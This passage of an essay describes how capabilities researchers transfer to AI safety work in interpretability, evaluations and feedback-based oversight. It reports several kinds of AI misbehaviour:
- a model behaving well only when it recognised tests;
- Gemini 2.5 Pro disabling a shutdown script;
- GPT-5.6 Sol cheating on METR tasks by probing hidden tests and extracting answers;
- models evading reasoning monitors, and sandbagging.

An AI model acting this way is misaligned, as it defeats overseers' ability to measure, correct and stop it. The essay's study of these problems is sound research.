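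Finally, the team tested whether the features affected Claude's answers, since a feature might become active whenever there is a bug and still have no effect on them. They forced the code-error feature to three times its usual maximum while Claude read a correct program, and Claude produced an error message. When they forced the feature strongly negative on a faulty program, Claude gave the output the program would have had without the bug. When they forced on a feature for addition, Claude answered that a function multiplying 1 by 2 returned 3.

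A machine learning engineer can easily write the code for such an intervention, and many have done something similar by removing part of a model to see whether its score drops. It is harder to recognize how little a successful test proves. Templeton and colleagues also found features related to deception, but they warned against reading much into them, because a model can represent lies without lying itself.

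### The engineering load

Early interpretability papers needed little engineering, but later work needed more as the models under study grew. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) named engineering as one of the field's major bottlenecks. The article was a recruitment advertisement, so Anthropic had reason to stress the point, but its examples are specific.

One problem was shuffling the activations. Activations from the same document resemble one another, and an autoencoder that receives them in order can learn patterns that come only from the order. At first the team's data fitted on one graphics processor and shuffling was trivial. By its 2023 study of a tiny one-layer model, the team had 100 terabytes of activations. Its quick solution was to split the shuffle among many jobs, but each job had to read the entire dataset, which eventually took days.

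The replacement works in passes. Each job reads only its own share of the data, shuffles it and splits it into 100 files. The first files from all the jobs together make up the first hundredth of the final order, though that hundredth still needs shuffling. One pass turns one large shuffle into 100 shuffles, each a hundredth of the size. If a machine can hold 100 gigabytes, one pass handles 100 gigabytes, two handle 10 terabytes and three handle 1,000 terabytes, so the team's data needed three. Someone with no background in AI could have solved this problem. Anthropic's engineers said it was not new, and they adapted their method from a blog post by Jane Street, a trading firm.

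Displaying the features was a similar problem. For each of several million features, the team wanted the passages in a 100-million-token dataset that activated it most, plus a random selection of others. These passages were scattered across the dataset, so the engineers had to add a pass that grouped the data by feature before any job could read it efficiently.

The interpretability team then had 18 members, with backgrounds including neuroscience, physics, mathematics and software engineering, and it wanted at least five more senior engineers. It preferred generalists who could build a data pipeline one week and run experiments the next. The team did not build good infrastructure for an idea until experiments suggested it worked, so many industrial engineers would have to relearn when to build infrastructure.

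Interpretability research on smaller models requires much less engineering. For *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues trained each autoencoder in about 12 hours on a single graphics processor. Many researchers download an autoencoder instead of training one. But Arthur Conmy, who mentors fellows in interpretability, calls fast execution "highly important" in the description of his project for MATS's summer 2026 programme. He finds it easier to steer a fellow's project than to teach someone to execute quickly from scratch. Engineers from capabilities teams usually already have that skill.

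### Four habits to learn

Newcomers first have to get used to thinking of activations as vectors with meanings. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives a good exercise for this in *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (2025). Readers collect 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, run both sets through a small model, and subtract the average activations of the sad set from those of the happy set. Adding the resulting direction to the model's activations while it writes should make its answers happier, and another model can score whether it does. An engineer could write the program in an afternoon, but may be new to the idea that subtracting two averages can isolate a concept, and to checking whether it has isolated something else, such as the length of the prompts.

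Causal tests guard against that kind of mistake. In activation patching, one of the techniques Nanda considers essential, a researcher runs a model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", and copies the activations at one point in the network from the first run into the second. If the model now answers "Paris", that point carries the information about the city. If it still answers "Rome", the information is somewhere else or in several places.

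People from capabilities research should find it easier to compare methods with simple baselines, because they know that a new method has to beat the old one. In interpretability, the baseline may be asking the model a question, which doesn't require looking inside it, or using a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda called himself a convert to probes, a "really simple, really boring technique" that works.

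Distrusting a pleasing explanation is probably the hardest habit to acquire, because people are good at finding meaning in examples. Korznikov and colleagues showed that the usual measurements can easily mislead. They made artificial activations from 3,200 known features to check whether autoencoders could find them. In the more realistic version of the test, four leading designs all explained about 71 percent of the variance, which looks respectable, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, and the best recovered 43 percent.

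They then trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping part of each autoencoder at or near its random starting values. These autoencoders did about as well as normal ones, though they should have done far worse. They scored 0.87 against the normal version's 0.90 for how interpretable their features were, 0.69 against 0.72 for picking out known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted changes to a model's answers.

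This result weakens the case for trusting millions of untested features on the basis of high average scores. It does not undermine the code-error feature, which Templeton and colleagues tested directly in several ways. They also found their features much easier to interpret than individual neurons, but neurons are an easier baseline to beat than a half-random autoencoder. The 2026 experiments used fairly small models, and most of the comparisons come from a single training run, so the exact scores matter less than how close they are. A capabilities researcher who has learned to trust a good score on fresh data would have to learn that these scores can be good even when what they supposedly measure is mostly missing.

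### Nanda's route into the field

Nanda's guide, last updated in September 2025, assumes basic Python and introductory machine learning. Its first stage lasts a month at most. Readers write a simple language model from scratch, learn a library for examining models, and practise patching, probing, using sparse autoencoders and finding text that most strongly activates part of a model. They need to know how to use an autoencoder but not how to train one. Nanda warns academics in particular against spending months reading papers before writing any code.

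The second stage is two to four weeks of throwaway projects, each lasting one to five days. In the third, readers work in sprints of one or two weeks and drop the project after each sprint unless it looks promising. He orders the skills by how long a learner waits for feedback, and advises starting with those where feedback comes soonest.

| Wait for feedback | Skills |
|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Writing, running and debugging experiments; interpreting a single result |
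| Days | Understanding the field's concepts; exploring without getting stuck; writing up results |
| Weeks | Choosing the next experiment; knowing when to change direction; spotting bad ideas early |
| Months | Coming up with good research ideas |

Someone from a capabilities team has already learned most of the skills in the first row and can skip much of the first month. One exception is noticing when an apparently clear result does not support one's conclusion, which Nanda thinks people are slow to learn. The second row includes working without a plan or a target, which many engineers will find uncomfortable. He expects researchers to spend more than half of many projects this way, trying to work out what is going on.

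Nanda says that people completely new to the field can often publish a paper at a top conference within a few months under his supervision at MATS. However, he chooses these people from a large pool and meets them regularly, and he does not say how many fail. Someone learning alone will probably take longer, especially over the lower rows of the table, where he considers a mentor most useful.

His advice to avoid projects that need a lot of computing power may also leave a gap in newcomers' experience. One reader of the guide agreed with the advice for beginners but pointed out that large clusters are hard to work with and that industry employers value experience training models on several processors at once. Newcomers from capabilities research are likely to have that experience already.

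### DeepMind's change of aims

In December 2025, Nanda's team announced that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) recommends that researchers instead choose a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, find a "proxy task" that gives measurable feedback on it, and try the simplest methods first. If about two weeks of exploration produce nothing useful, the default is to try something else.

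The team had reached this view partly through its own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. It had measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct activations at a given level of sparsity. Accuracy improved, but the researchers could not tell how much the improvement mattered. They learned more when they tested the autoencoders on specific tasks. For example, they had predicted that classifiers built on a few interpretable features would perform better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders were still useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

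In another example, Anthropic's existing alignment tests found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. A team led by Jack Lindsey found a direction in the model's activations that represented awareness of being tested, and subtracted it. Misaligned behaviour then appeared in about 8 percent of cases. The simple direction worked at least as well as features from sparse autoencoders, a method researchers had spent years developing.

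The DeepMind team sometimes investigated a model's behavior without examining its internals. In one case, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down before it had finished a set of mathematics problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. After they changed the prompt to state that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

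This brings interpretability closer to ordinary machine learning research in some respects, because the new approach needs less specialised theory and relies on clear tasks, strong baselines and quick decisions, which are familiar to anyone from a capabilities team. But the autoencoder work of 2024 already resembled ordinary machine learning, with a standard metric and a steady stream of designs that improved it. Its failure was that researchers improved the metric without asking what it meant. An engineer who joins a pragmatic team and only tries to raise the score on a proxy task could repeat the mistake. The team's own example is a lie detector that catches a model only when it writes "I should lie now", which would score perfectly on a badly designed test but miss any deception that mattered.

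Other researchers think the change goes too far. Richard Ngo, commenting on the announcement, argued that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that nobody could have planned them by working backwards from their uses. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) objects that interpretability now has to compete with methods that avoid its overhead by never looking inside a model. On this view, interpretability work survives only if it outperforms those methods, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. The DeepMind team accepts that some researchers should keep doing basic science, but its members disagree about how many. The team admires the results of Lindsey's team, which explores freely and uses measurable tasks mainly to check its findings at the end. The habits of capabilities research are therefore more useful on some interpretability teams than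 on others.

### Entrants and the retraining they needed

Tom Henighan is one of the clearest examples of a researcher moving from capabilities to interpretability. He co-wrote the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3 and was later the corresponding author of *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Both projects relied on scaling laws and very large training runs.

Nanda studied pure mathematics at Cambridge until 2020, and within a few years he was running DeepMind's interpretability team. When 80,000 Hours asked how he had done so much so early, he said it was "mostly luck" and that he had been "in the right place at the right time". The field was tiny when he joined, so a newcomer could quickly become one of its most experienced people. His career is therefore poor evidence of how long the same move from mathematics would take now.

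In 2024, Anthropic's engineers described research and engineering as "inseparable" in their own experience. Team members often switched between the two, improving the system until it could support a new experiment and then returning to the research. The engineers kept using their engineering skills every day after moving into interpretability. They were also trying to recruit more engineers, so they had little reason to dwell on the difficulties.

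An engineer who builds pipelines and training systems can probably become useful after a few weeks of learning the field's vocabulary and tools. An experienced machine learning researcher who wants to run experiments under supervision might need one to three months, judging by the length of Nanda's first two stages and the time his fellows take to produce papers. MATS's interviewees gave a longer estimate in 2024 of six months or more for some iterators across safety research, though they may have had a higher standard in mind. Learning to choose good questions and recognize false explanations takes longer, and nobody has measured how long.

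Mathematical work is harder to enter. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit developing a theoretical approach to explaining neural networks, asked MATS applicants in 2026 for a strong mathematical background. MATS interpretability mentors as a group also gave mathematics more weight than engineering when choosing applicants, even though Nanda's basic course requires little mathematics beyond linear algebra. Some of them may treat mathematical ability as a sign of careful reasoning. If so, a good engineer without strong mathematical ability could be ready for much of the work but still have trouble getting a place.

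## Evaluations

Mathematics is less of a barrier in evaluations than in interpretability. MATS's evaluation mentors gave it no positive weight when choosing applicants. Capabilities teams also already spend much of their time testing models, but usually to find out whether a new model is better than the last one. A safety team may need to know whether a model can do something dangerous.

METR's time-horizon evaluation, for example, estimates the longest software task an AI system can complete on its own about half the time, measuring length by how long a skilled person needs. The table lists the evaluation's steps and the main skill each requires.

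| Step | Result | Main skill |
|---|---|---|
| State the threat | A claim specific enough to test | Subject expertise |
| Write tasks | Problems that only a system with the ability can solve | Subject expertise, software engineering |
| Build the environment | A sealed-off computer system where the model can work | Software engineering |
| Draw out the model's best performance | Prompts, tools and settings that let the model do as well as it can | Machine learning |
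| Measure human performance | Times or success rates for comparison | Statistics, subject expertise |
| Score the attempts | A verdict on each attempt | Software engineering, subject expertise |
| Put an error range on the result | An estimate with an interval | Statistics |
| Write up the result | An account of what the result does and does not show | Subject expertise, statistics |

### From a threat to a working test

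According to METR's 2026 job description *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, the organisation concentrates on threats from misaligned AI systems and from the automation of AI research. Nobody can test for these threats directly, so evaluators first have to work out which abilities a system would need to pose them. One candidate is the ability to finish long software projects without help. Capabilities researchers know what AI research involves, so they are well placed to judge whether a set of tasks resembles it. They may have thought less about how a system that can do those tasks could cause harm.

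The tasks then have to be hard for the right reasons. *The latest AI scaling graph*, by Marcus, describes a METR task in which the model writes code to process payments from different time zones and in different currencies, without recording any payment twice. The specification runs to 3,000 words, and human experts took an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes. Marcus criticizes METR's conclusions but praises the care that went into the problems. METR keeps most of them unpublished so that developers cannot train on them.

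Each attempt runs in a container, a package of software isolated from the rest of the machine. METR runs many thousands of containers at once. In its job listings, METR (2026) sought an engineer with at least eight years' experience of cloud infrastructure to manage them, and listed "familiarity with the wacky world of AI safety" only as a bonus.

Elicitation, the evaluators' term for drawing out a model's best performance, is mostly machine learning. A language model needs software that lets it run commands, see the results and try again, and its score can depend heavily on how well that software works. A model that fails because of poor tools looks safer than it is. In its 2024 job posting *Machine Learning Research Engineer/Scientist*, METR advertised for researchers to measure how different elicitation techniques changed its results.

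When capabilities teams train models by reinforcement learning, they build almost the same thing as an evaluation. The model attempts a task in a software environment, a program scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. An evaluation has the same three parts, but researchers report the score instead of using it to train the model. OpenAI's *Research Engineer, Frontier Evals & Environments* describes a job that covers both uses, on the team that trains the company's agents. The engineer builds training environments, measures what models can do and helps steer the largest training runs. People in this role built several public benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on software problems.

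Engineers who move from capabilities research to evaluations can use nearly all their skill in building tasks, environments and elicitation tools, and some evaluators have left to build training environments. Training and evaluation differ in which tasks are useful. A model learns most from training tasks at which it sometimes succeeds, whereas an evaluation also needs tasks that current models can't do, because otherwise it can't show their limits.

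It is difficult to design evaluations that new models won't soon pass. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network for testing whether models can carry out a cyberattack. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would complete it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra completed it in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

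### Security and biology

Zero Energy also had a fault that an engineer without security experience might have thought minor. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though they still had no login credentials. The test was supposed to include getting into the network, but because of the error it mainly measured what a model could do once inside, a different stage of an attack that calls for different defences. AISI disclosed the error and plans to test both starting positions separately.

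The AI Security Institute (AISI) hires people who can recognise such differences. The successful candidate for its *Cyber Security researcher* role, an older listing that was still open in September 2026, would design hacking challenges and advise machine learning scientists on interpreting the results. Candidates needed experience in at least one relevant area, such as penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). Cyber security is fairly close to software engineering, and someone from a capabilities team could learn enough to contribute while working beside specialists.

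Biology is further from AI capabilities research. The AI Security Institute sought a *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio* with a doctorate in virology or a related subject, or equivalent practical experience. Applicants did not need to be machine learning researchers. The job included identifying where a model's output is scientifically meaningful and where it is "merely plausible-sounding". A fluent answer about laboratory work can leave out something that only a person who has done the work would notice is missing. An automatic scoring program will reward that answer unless an expert has told the program's developers what to look for.

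In its job listing *Researcher, Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks*, OpenAI gave one person responsibility for the "scientific validity" of tests covering biology, chemistry and other dangerous fields, but named no biology qualification. It asked for experience in machine learning engineering, monitoring, building applications with language models or another technical field relevant to AI risk. OpenAI probably expected an engineer to run the evaluations and get the biology from colleagues or outside experts, though a biologist could have qualified under the last category. Under that arrangement, a capabilities engineer can lead a biology evaluation but has to know when to distrust their own interpretation of the results.

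### Human testers and error ranges

Engineers are the subject experts for METR's software tasks, but few of them will have used other people's performance as a measurement. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the time human experts take on a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. The estimate of a model's ability therefore depends on whom METR recruits, how it instructs them and what it does when they give up.

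Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's testers were too few and too unrepresentative to support its conclusions. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much the human completion times matter. METR averaged the times of the successful attempts at each task and treated the result as exact. If two people finish a task in 4 and 6 hours and a third gives up after 10, the average of the successes is 5 hours. But the third person would have needed more than 10 hours, so the average for all three is more than about 6.7 hours. A model that solves this task should therefore be credited with a longer task than METR's average implies.

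Including failed attempts raised the models' time horizons by 28 to 47 percent. If the human times were all too high or all too low by as much as people usually differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. Yet the doubling time, the months it takes the best models' horizon to double, changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The source is an unreviewed blog post, and AI wrote nearly all its code, but the pattern makes sense because an error that affects every model equally does not change the doubling time.

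A capabilities researcher may be too relaxed about benchmark errors that affect every model equally. If a benchmark makes every model look 40 percent better than it is, a team can still use it to choose between two training runs. But safety evaluators often have to compare a model with a fixed threshold of danger, and a 40 percent error can put the model on the wrong side of it.

The statistics of the final estimate are less exotic. METR fits a logistic curve, which in simplified form gives the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours:

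- chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *h* is the 50 percent time horizon, and *k* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *k* is 1, a model with a horizon of 12 hours succeeds at a third of 24-hour tasks and 80 percent of 3-hour tasks. To estimate *h* accurately, METR needs plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than *h*. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, so METR had little evidence of where its ability ran out. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Many machine learning engineers could fit this curve in an hour, but they may be less used to limiting their claims to what such a wide interval supports.

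There is a further problem from measurement theory that more data cannot solve. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that one degree Celsius is the same amount of extra heat anywhere on the scale, while no measure of AI capability has units like that. Nobody knows whether going from a one-hour time horizon to two hours is the same gain in ability as going from 10 hours to 20, though both are doublings. Lewis argues that every benchmark measures something related to capability rather than capability itself.

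The gap between benchmark results and performance on real work can be large. In November 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on real work from its own office. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that led its index of benchmark results. METR has also listed ways its own original tasks differ from real work. For example, a program can score all of them, and mistakes have severe consequences in only a few.

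### Cheating and awareness of tests

Capabilities engineers already know to watch for cheating, which makes a model look more capable than it is. A model could also deliberately perform badly, which evaluators call sandbagging. A capabilities team has less reason to look for this because it normally trains models to score as high as they can.

When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it had an AI system review the model's written reasoning for signs of sandbagging. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose and caught many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). This method works only while models write down what they are doing. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being tested than its predecessor did, and that it was better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some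 tests (quoted in thezvi, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Evaluators now have to ask whether a model would have behaved the same way if it had thought the task was real.

In June 2026 METR (2026) published a summary of its pre-release tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. METR defines cheating as raising a score by exploiting bugs in the environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code describing the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run with the same agent software.

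The time horizon then depended on what METR did with the attempts in which the model cheated. A small invented example shows why. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks, and it succeeds honestly in three, fails honestly in three and cheats in four. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure, 70 percent if it counts as success and 50 percent if the four attempts are thrown out. The horizon is therefore below 16 hours, above 16 hours or exactly 16 hours, from the same ten attempts. METR got these results from its real data:

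| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval | What the treatment assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model could not have done the task honestly |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The remaining attempts are representative |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported | The model could have done the task honestly, or cheating is part of the ability in question |

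*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that time horizons double about every four months. At that rate, the gap between the lowest and highest estimates equals about a year and a half of progress.

METR could reduce the problem by closing the loopholes it found and running the tasks again, and it suspects that the wording of prompts and instructions also affects how often models cheat. But engineering can't determine which of the three treatments is right for the attempts METR already had, because each fits a different question. Counting a copied hidden answer as success makes little sense if the worry is automated research, since copying is no evidence that a model can write 20 hours' worth of good software. But finding the hidden answer may be the ability that matters if the worry is a model that breaks out of the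 systems meant to contain it.

METR usually counts cheating as failure. This gives the lowest estimate of a model's ability and may understate the danger, since a model that cheated on a task might well have been able to do it honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts instead left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. This conclusion is reasonable but rests partly on the developer's own figures. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post. METR says it understood the review to be about confidentiality and changed no conclusions because of it, but it warns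 readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR was also somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected the model's cheating and attempts to conceal misconduct and had told METR about them, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to hide its misbehaviour.

AI systems do not yet seem capable of this kind of judgement. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included a task in which models designed new evaluations. METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America, which relays a report by *MIT Technology Review*. Newsroom America gives no comparison with designs by people.

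### What employers ask for

METR divides evaluation work among people with different strengths. It requires the people who run its evaluations to be strong software engineers who work quickly and pay close attention to detail, including by spotting bugs in records of a model's attempts. Research taste and good writing are only "nice to haves" for this job. An engineer from a capabilities team could meet these requirements with little retraining.

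The research post is a harder move. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, from March 2026, asks for people who can turn a confusing question into a useful result and who "reliably notice important but subtle methodological limitations". METR doesn't expect software engineering to be a large part of the job for narrowly focused researchers. OpenAI's *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety*, which covers testing the company's own measures of cheating and sandbagging, similarly asks for candidates who can set priorities in "domains with weak feedback loops", which years of raising benchmark scores may not have taught them to do.

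Some employers hire separate staff to run studies of people. In 2025 METR listed jobs for a human data lead and a human data pipeline engineer separately from its other research and engineering posts. The UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, advertised for a scientist to join a human behavioural research team. A newcomer to a large team may never have to run such a study, though on a small team there may be nobody else to do it.

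Job descriptions are limited evidence of what evaluators need. They describe the people an employer wants, who may differ from the people it hires, and both METR and AISI encourage people who do not match the description to apply. They also reflect a team's gaps at one moment. METR was mainly recruiting people to run evaluations in mid-2026, possibly because it already had enough researchers to design them. OpenAI does not mention biology qualifications, but its team may still include biologists. None of the descriptions indicates how long a capabilities engineer takes to become good at the work.

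METR's hiring process can include a coding test, paid work tests and a trial of about two days in the office, according to its *Careers* page. Comparing how applicants from capabilities teams and safety teams perform in these assessments would test skill transfer much better than comparing job advertisements.

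## Oversight and training from feedback

Unlike evaluators, oversight researchers try to change how a model behaves, usually by training it on judgements of its work. The best-known technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which began as safety research and became a standard part of building commercial chatbots. Oversight researchers also study how to supervise a model that is better at the task than its supervisor, a problem that rarely arises in ordinary model training.

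### How human feedback trains a model

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that does what users ask. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to some of roughly 13,000 prompts. They then trained GPT-3 to imitate answers like these, which gave them a starting model.

Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The team used these pairs to train a reward model, a language model that outputs a single score *r* for an answer instead of text. Its loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise choices:

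- chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B))
- loss = −log(chance the reward model gave to the answer the person actually preferred)

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that the contractor prefers A is 73 percent. The loss is 0.31 if the contractor prefers A and 1.31 if the contractor prefers B. A surprising choice therefore shifts the scores strongly toward the contractor's preference, much as an upset shifts chess ratings.

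In the last step, the starting model answers about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm maximises the score minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

- *r* − *β* log(*p*new / *p*start)

Here *p*new is the probability the model now gives its answer, and *p*start is the probability the starting model gave it. If *β* is 0.1, an answer that has become 1,000 times as likely loses about 0.69 points. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates the contractors' preferences. A model that drifts too far from the starting model can produce answers that score well but that people would dislike.

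All three steps are ordinary model training, and the difficulties were ordinary training problems. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because each answer appeared in several pairs. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from each prompt together. Reward models with 175 billion parameters could be unstable in training, so they used models with 6 billion. An engineer from a capabilities team would recognise both problems and could work on them without learning new skills. It makes sense that MATS's oversight mentors gave more weight to software engineering than to mathematics.

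### From a safety project to ChatGPT

In safety research, the method goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and chose the better clip, usually within three to five seconds. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to specify in a hand-written reward function.

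The researchers, from OpenAI and DeepMind, gave both a safety reason and a capabilities reason for the work. An AI system may satisfy the reward function its designers wrote without doing what they wanted, and reinforcement learning could do far more if it did not need a well-specified reward function. They trained the agents with existing algorithms, adjusting only one setting, so the first transfer of skill was from capabilities research into safety.

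Paul Christiano describes transfer in the other direction in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). In mid-2017 he and Alec Radford, who later introduced generative pre-training at OpenAI, built a prototype of RLHF with language models, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving started a larger team in 2018, which had to build much of its own infrastructure and finished its first project in 2019. Christiano then took over and refined RLHF until it seemed ready for production. Some of the team began applying it to products, and that effort, led by Ryan Lowe, became a separate team.

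This is one participant's recollection, but other evidence supports it. Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT as a joint project of OpenAI's Alignment team and name Lowe and Jan Leike as its leaders. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), also from OpenAI, calls RLHF a core part of training assistants such as ChatGPT. Safety researchers had developed RLHF to the point of commercial use, and some of them also did the commercial work.

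### The dispute over Christiano's work

Christiano's critics object to that success. One of them, in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, guessed that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and attributed most of that effect to RLHF. The critic believed that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that the only other capabilities-focused laboratory to have built its own RLHF system was Anthropic, some of whose staff came from OpenAI.

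Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and because the public had not noticed how much the underlying models had improved. He pointed to two OpenAI models released before ChatGPT, one trained only on good examples and the other with RLHF, and said the difference between them was modest. Commenters noted that OpenAI may also have changed the training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of RLHF. The critic countered with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was apparently trained without RLHF and behaved too badly to be commercially viable. Microsoft may simply have trained it poorly, so this example does not isolate the effect of RLHF either.

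The two sides were closer than they first appeared, though none of their figures was based on a measurement. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at between $200 billion and $500 billion, and Christiano was willing to accept that ChatGPT had increased it by 2 to 5 percent. Christiano guessed that an increase of that size would make artificial general intelligence, AI able to do most of what people can, arrive one or two weeks sooner, while the critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks. Christiano also made what he called a wild guess that his own work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent.

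In favour of RLHF research, Christiano argues that researchers cannot make much progress on harder alignment problems until somebody has solved the basic ones. More ambitious oversight methods also learn from expensive human judgements, so they need the same components. People who have made one such method work are also better placed to build the next. He does not accept that progress on RLHF automatically counts as progress on alignment. The objection he found most compelling was that the follow-up methods did not work well on models as weak as GPT-3, so safety researchers could have spent those years on something else and let other people develop RLHF when they needed it.

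Both sides assume that the skills transfer easily. The critic's complaint makes sense only if a safety team's work was directly useful for building a product. Christiano's defence depends on the claim that capabilities researchers would have developed RLHF anyway, which means they already had the skills. They disagree about whether safety researchers should do work that capabilities researchers are equally able to do.

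### Checking each step of a solution

A model can reach the right answer to a mathematics problem through two mistakes that cancel out. Outcome supervision, which rewards the model only for its final answers, reinforces those mistakes too. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) compared outcome supervision with process supervision, in which people judge each step.

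Contractors marked steps as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and the researchers used the marks only up to the first mistake. The training set contained 800,000 marks on 75,000 solutions. The researchers used it to train a reward model that estimates the chance that each step is right and multiplies these chances to score the solution. A ten-step solution in which every step has a 98 percent chance of being right scores 0.82. If one of those chances is 30 percent instead, the score falls to 0.25.

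The researchers tested the reward model by generating many solutions to each problem and selecting the one it scored highest. The selected solution had the right answer for 78.2 percent of 500 test problems. On more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the figure was 72.9 percent, compared with 63.8 percent for a reward model trained on outcomes and 61.3 percent for taking the most common answer. Because the two reward models had been trained on different data, the researchers also ran a smaller experiment with identical solutions, and process supervision again gave better results.

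The project also shows how active learning, an ordinary machine learning technique, can serve oversight. Contractors' time was expensive, so the researchers mostly showed them solutions that had the wrong answer but that the current reward model rated highly. In a simulation, choosing examples in roughly this way made the data about 2.6 times as efficient. Capabilities researchers value active learning because it saves money, but oversight researchers can also use it to find cases the reward model gets wrong.

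The work is hard to classify as either capabilities or alignment research. Lightman and colleagues, including Leike, who led alignment work, argued that process supervision helps alignment because people can follow the reasoning more easily and the model is rewarded for reasoning in ways people endorse. But in a talk on OpenAI's forum, Hunter Lightman said he had been working on MathGen, a team whose purpose was to improve models' mathematics. He had joined OpenAI about a year and a half before the talk, having previously built data infrastructure for self-driving cars.

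The people involved are the clearest link to later reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's credits for o1, its first such model, list four of the ten authors as "foundational contributors" and a fifth as a contributor. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, Alex Wei, another member of MathGen, describes preparing a model for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

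None of this establishes that o1 learned from marks on individual steps. Lightman and colleagues chose not to use reinforcement learning to improve the model that wrote the solutions. Many later developers have trained models on results that a program can check, such as a numerical answer, so they do not need a learned model to judge the outcome. Lightman and colleagues brought their experience of training and judging mathematical reasoning from the 2023 work to o1, but the credits do not show how much of the 2023 method o1 used.

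### Supervisors weaker than the model

All these methods assume that people can recognise good work. Burns and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code, which nobody could check reliably. No superhuman model existed for people to supervise, so they used a small model to supervise a large one.

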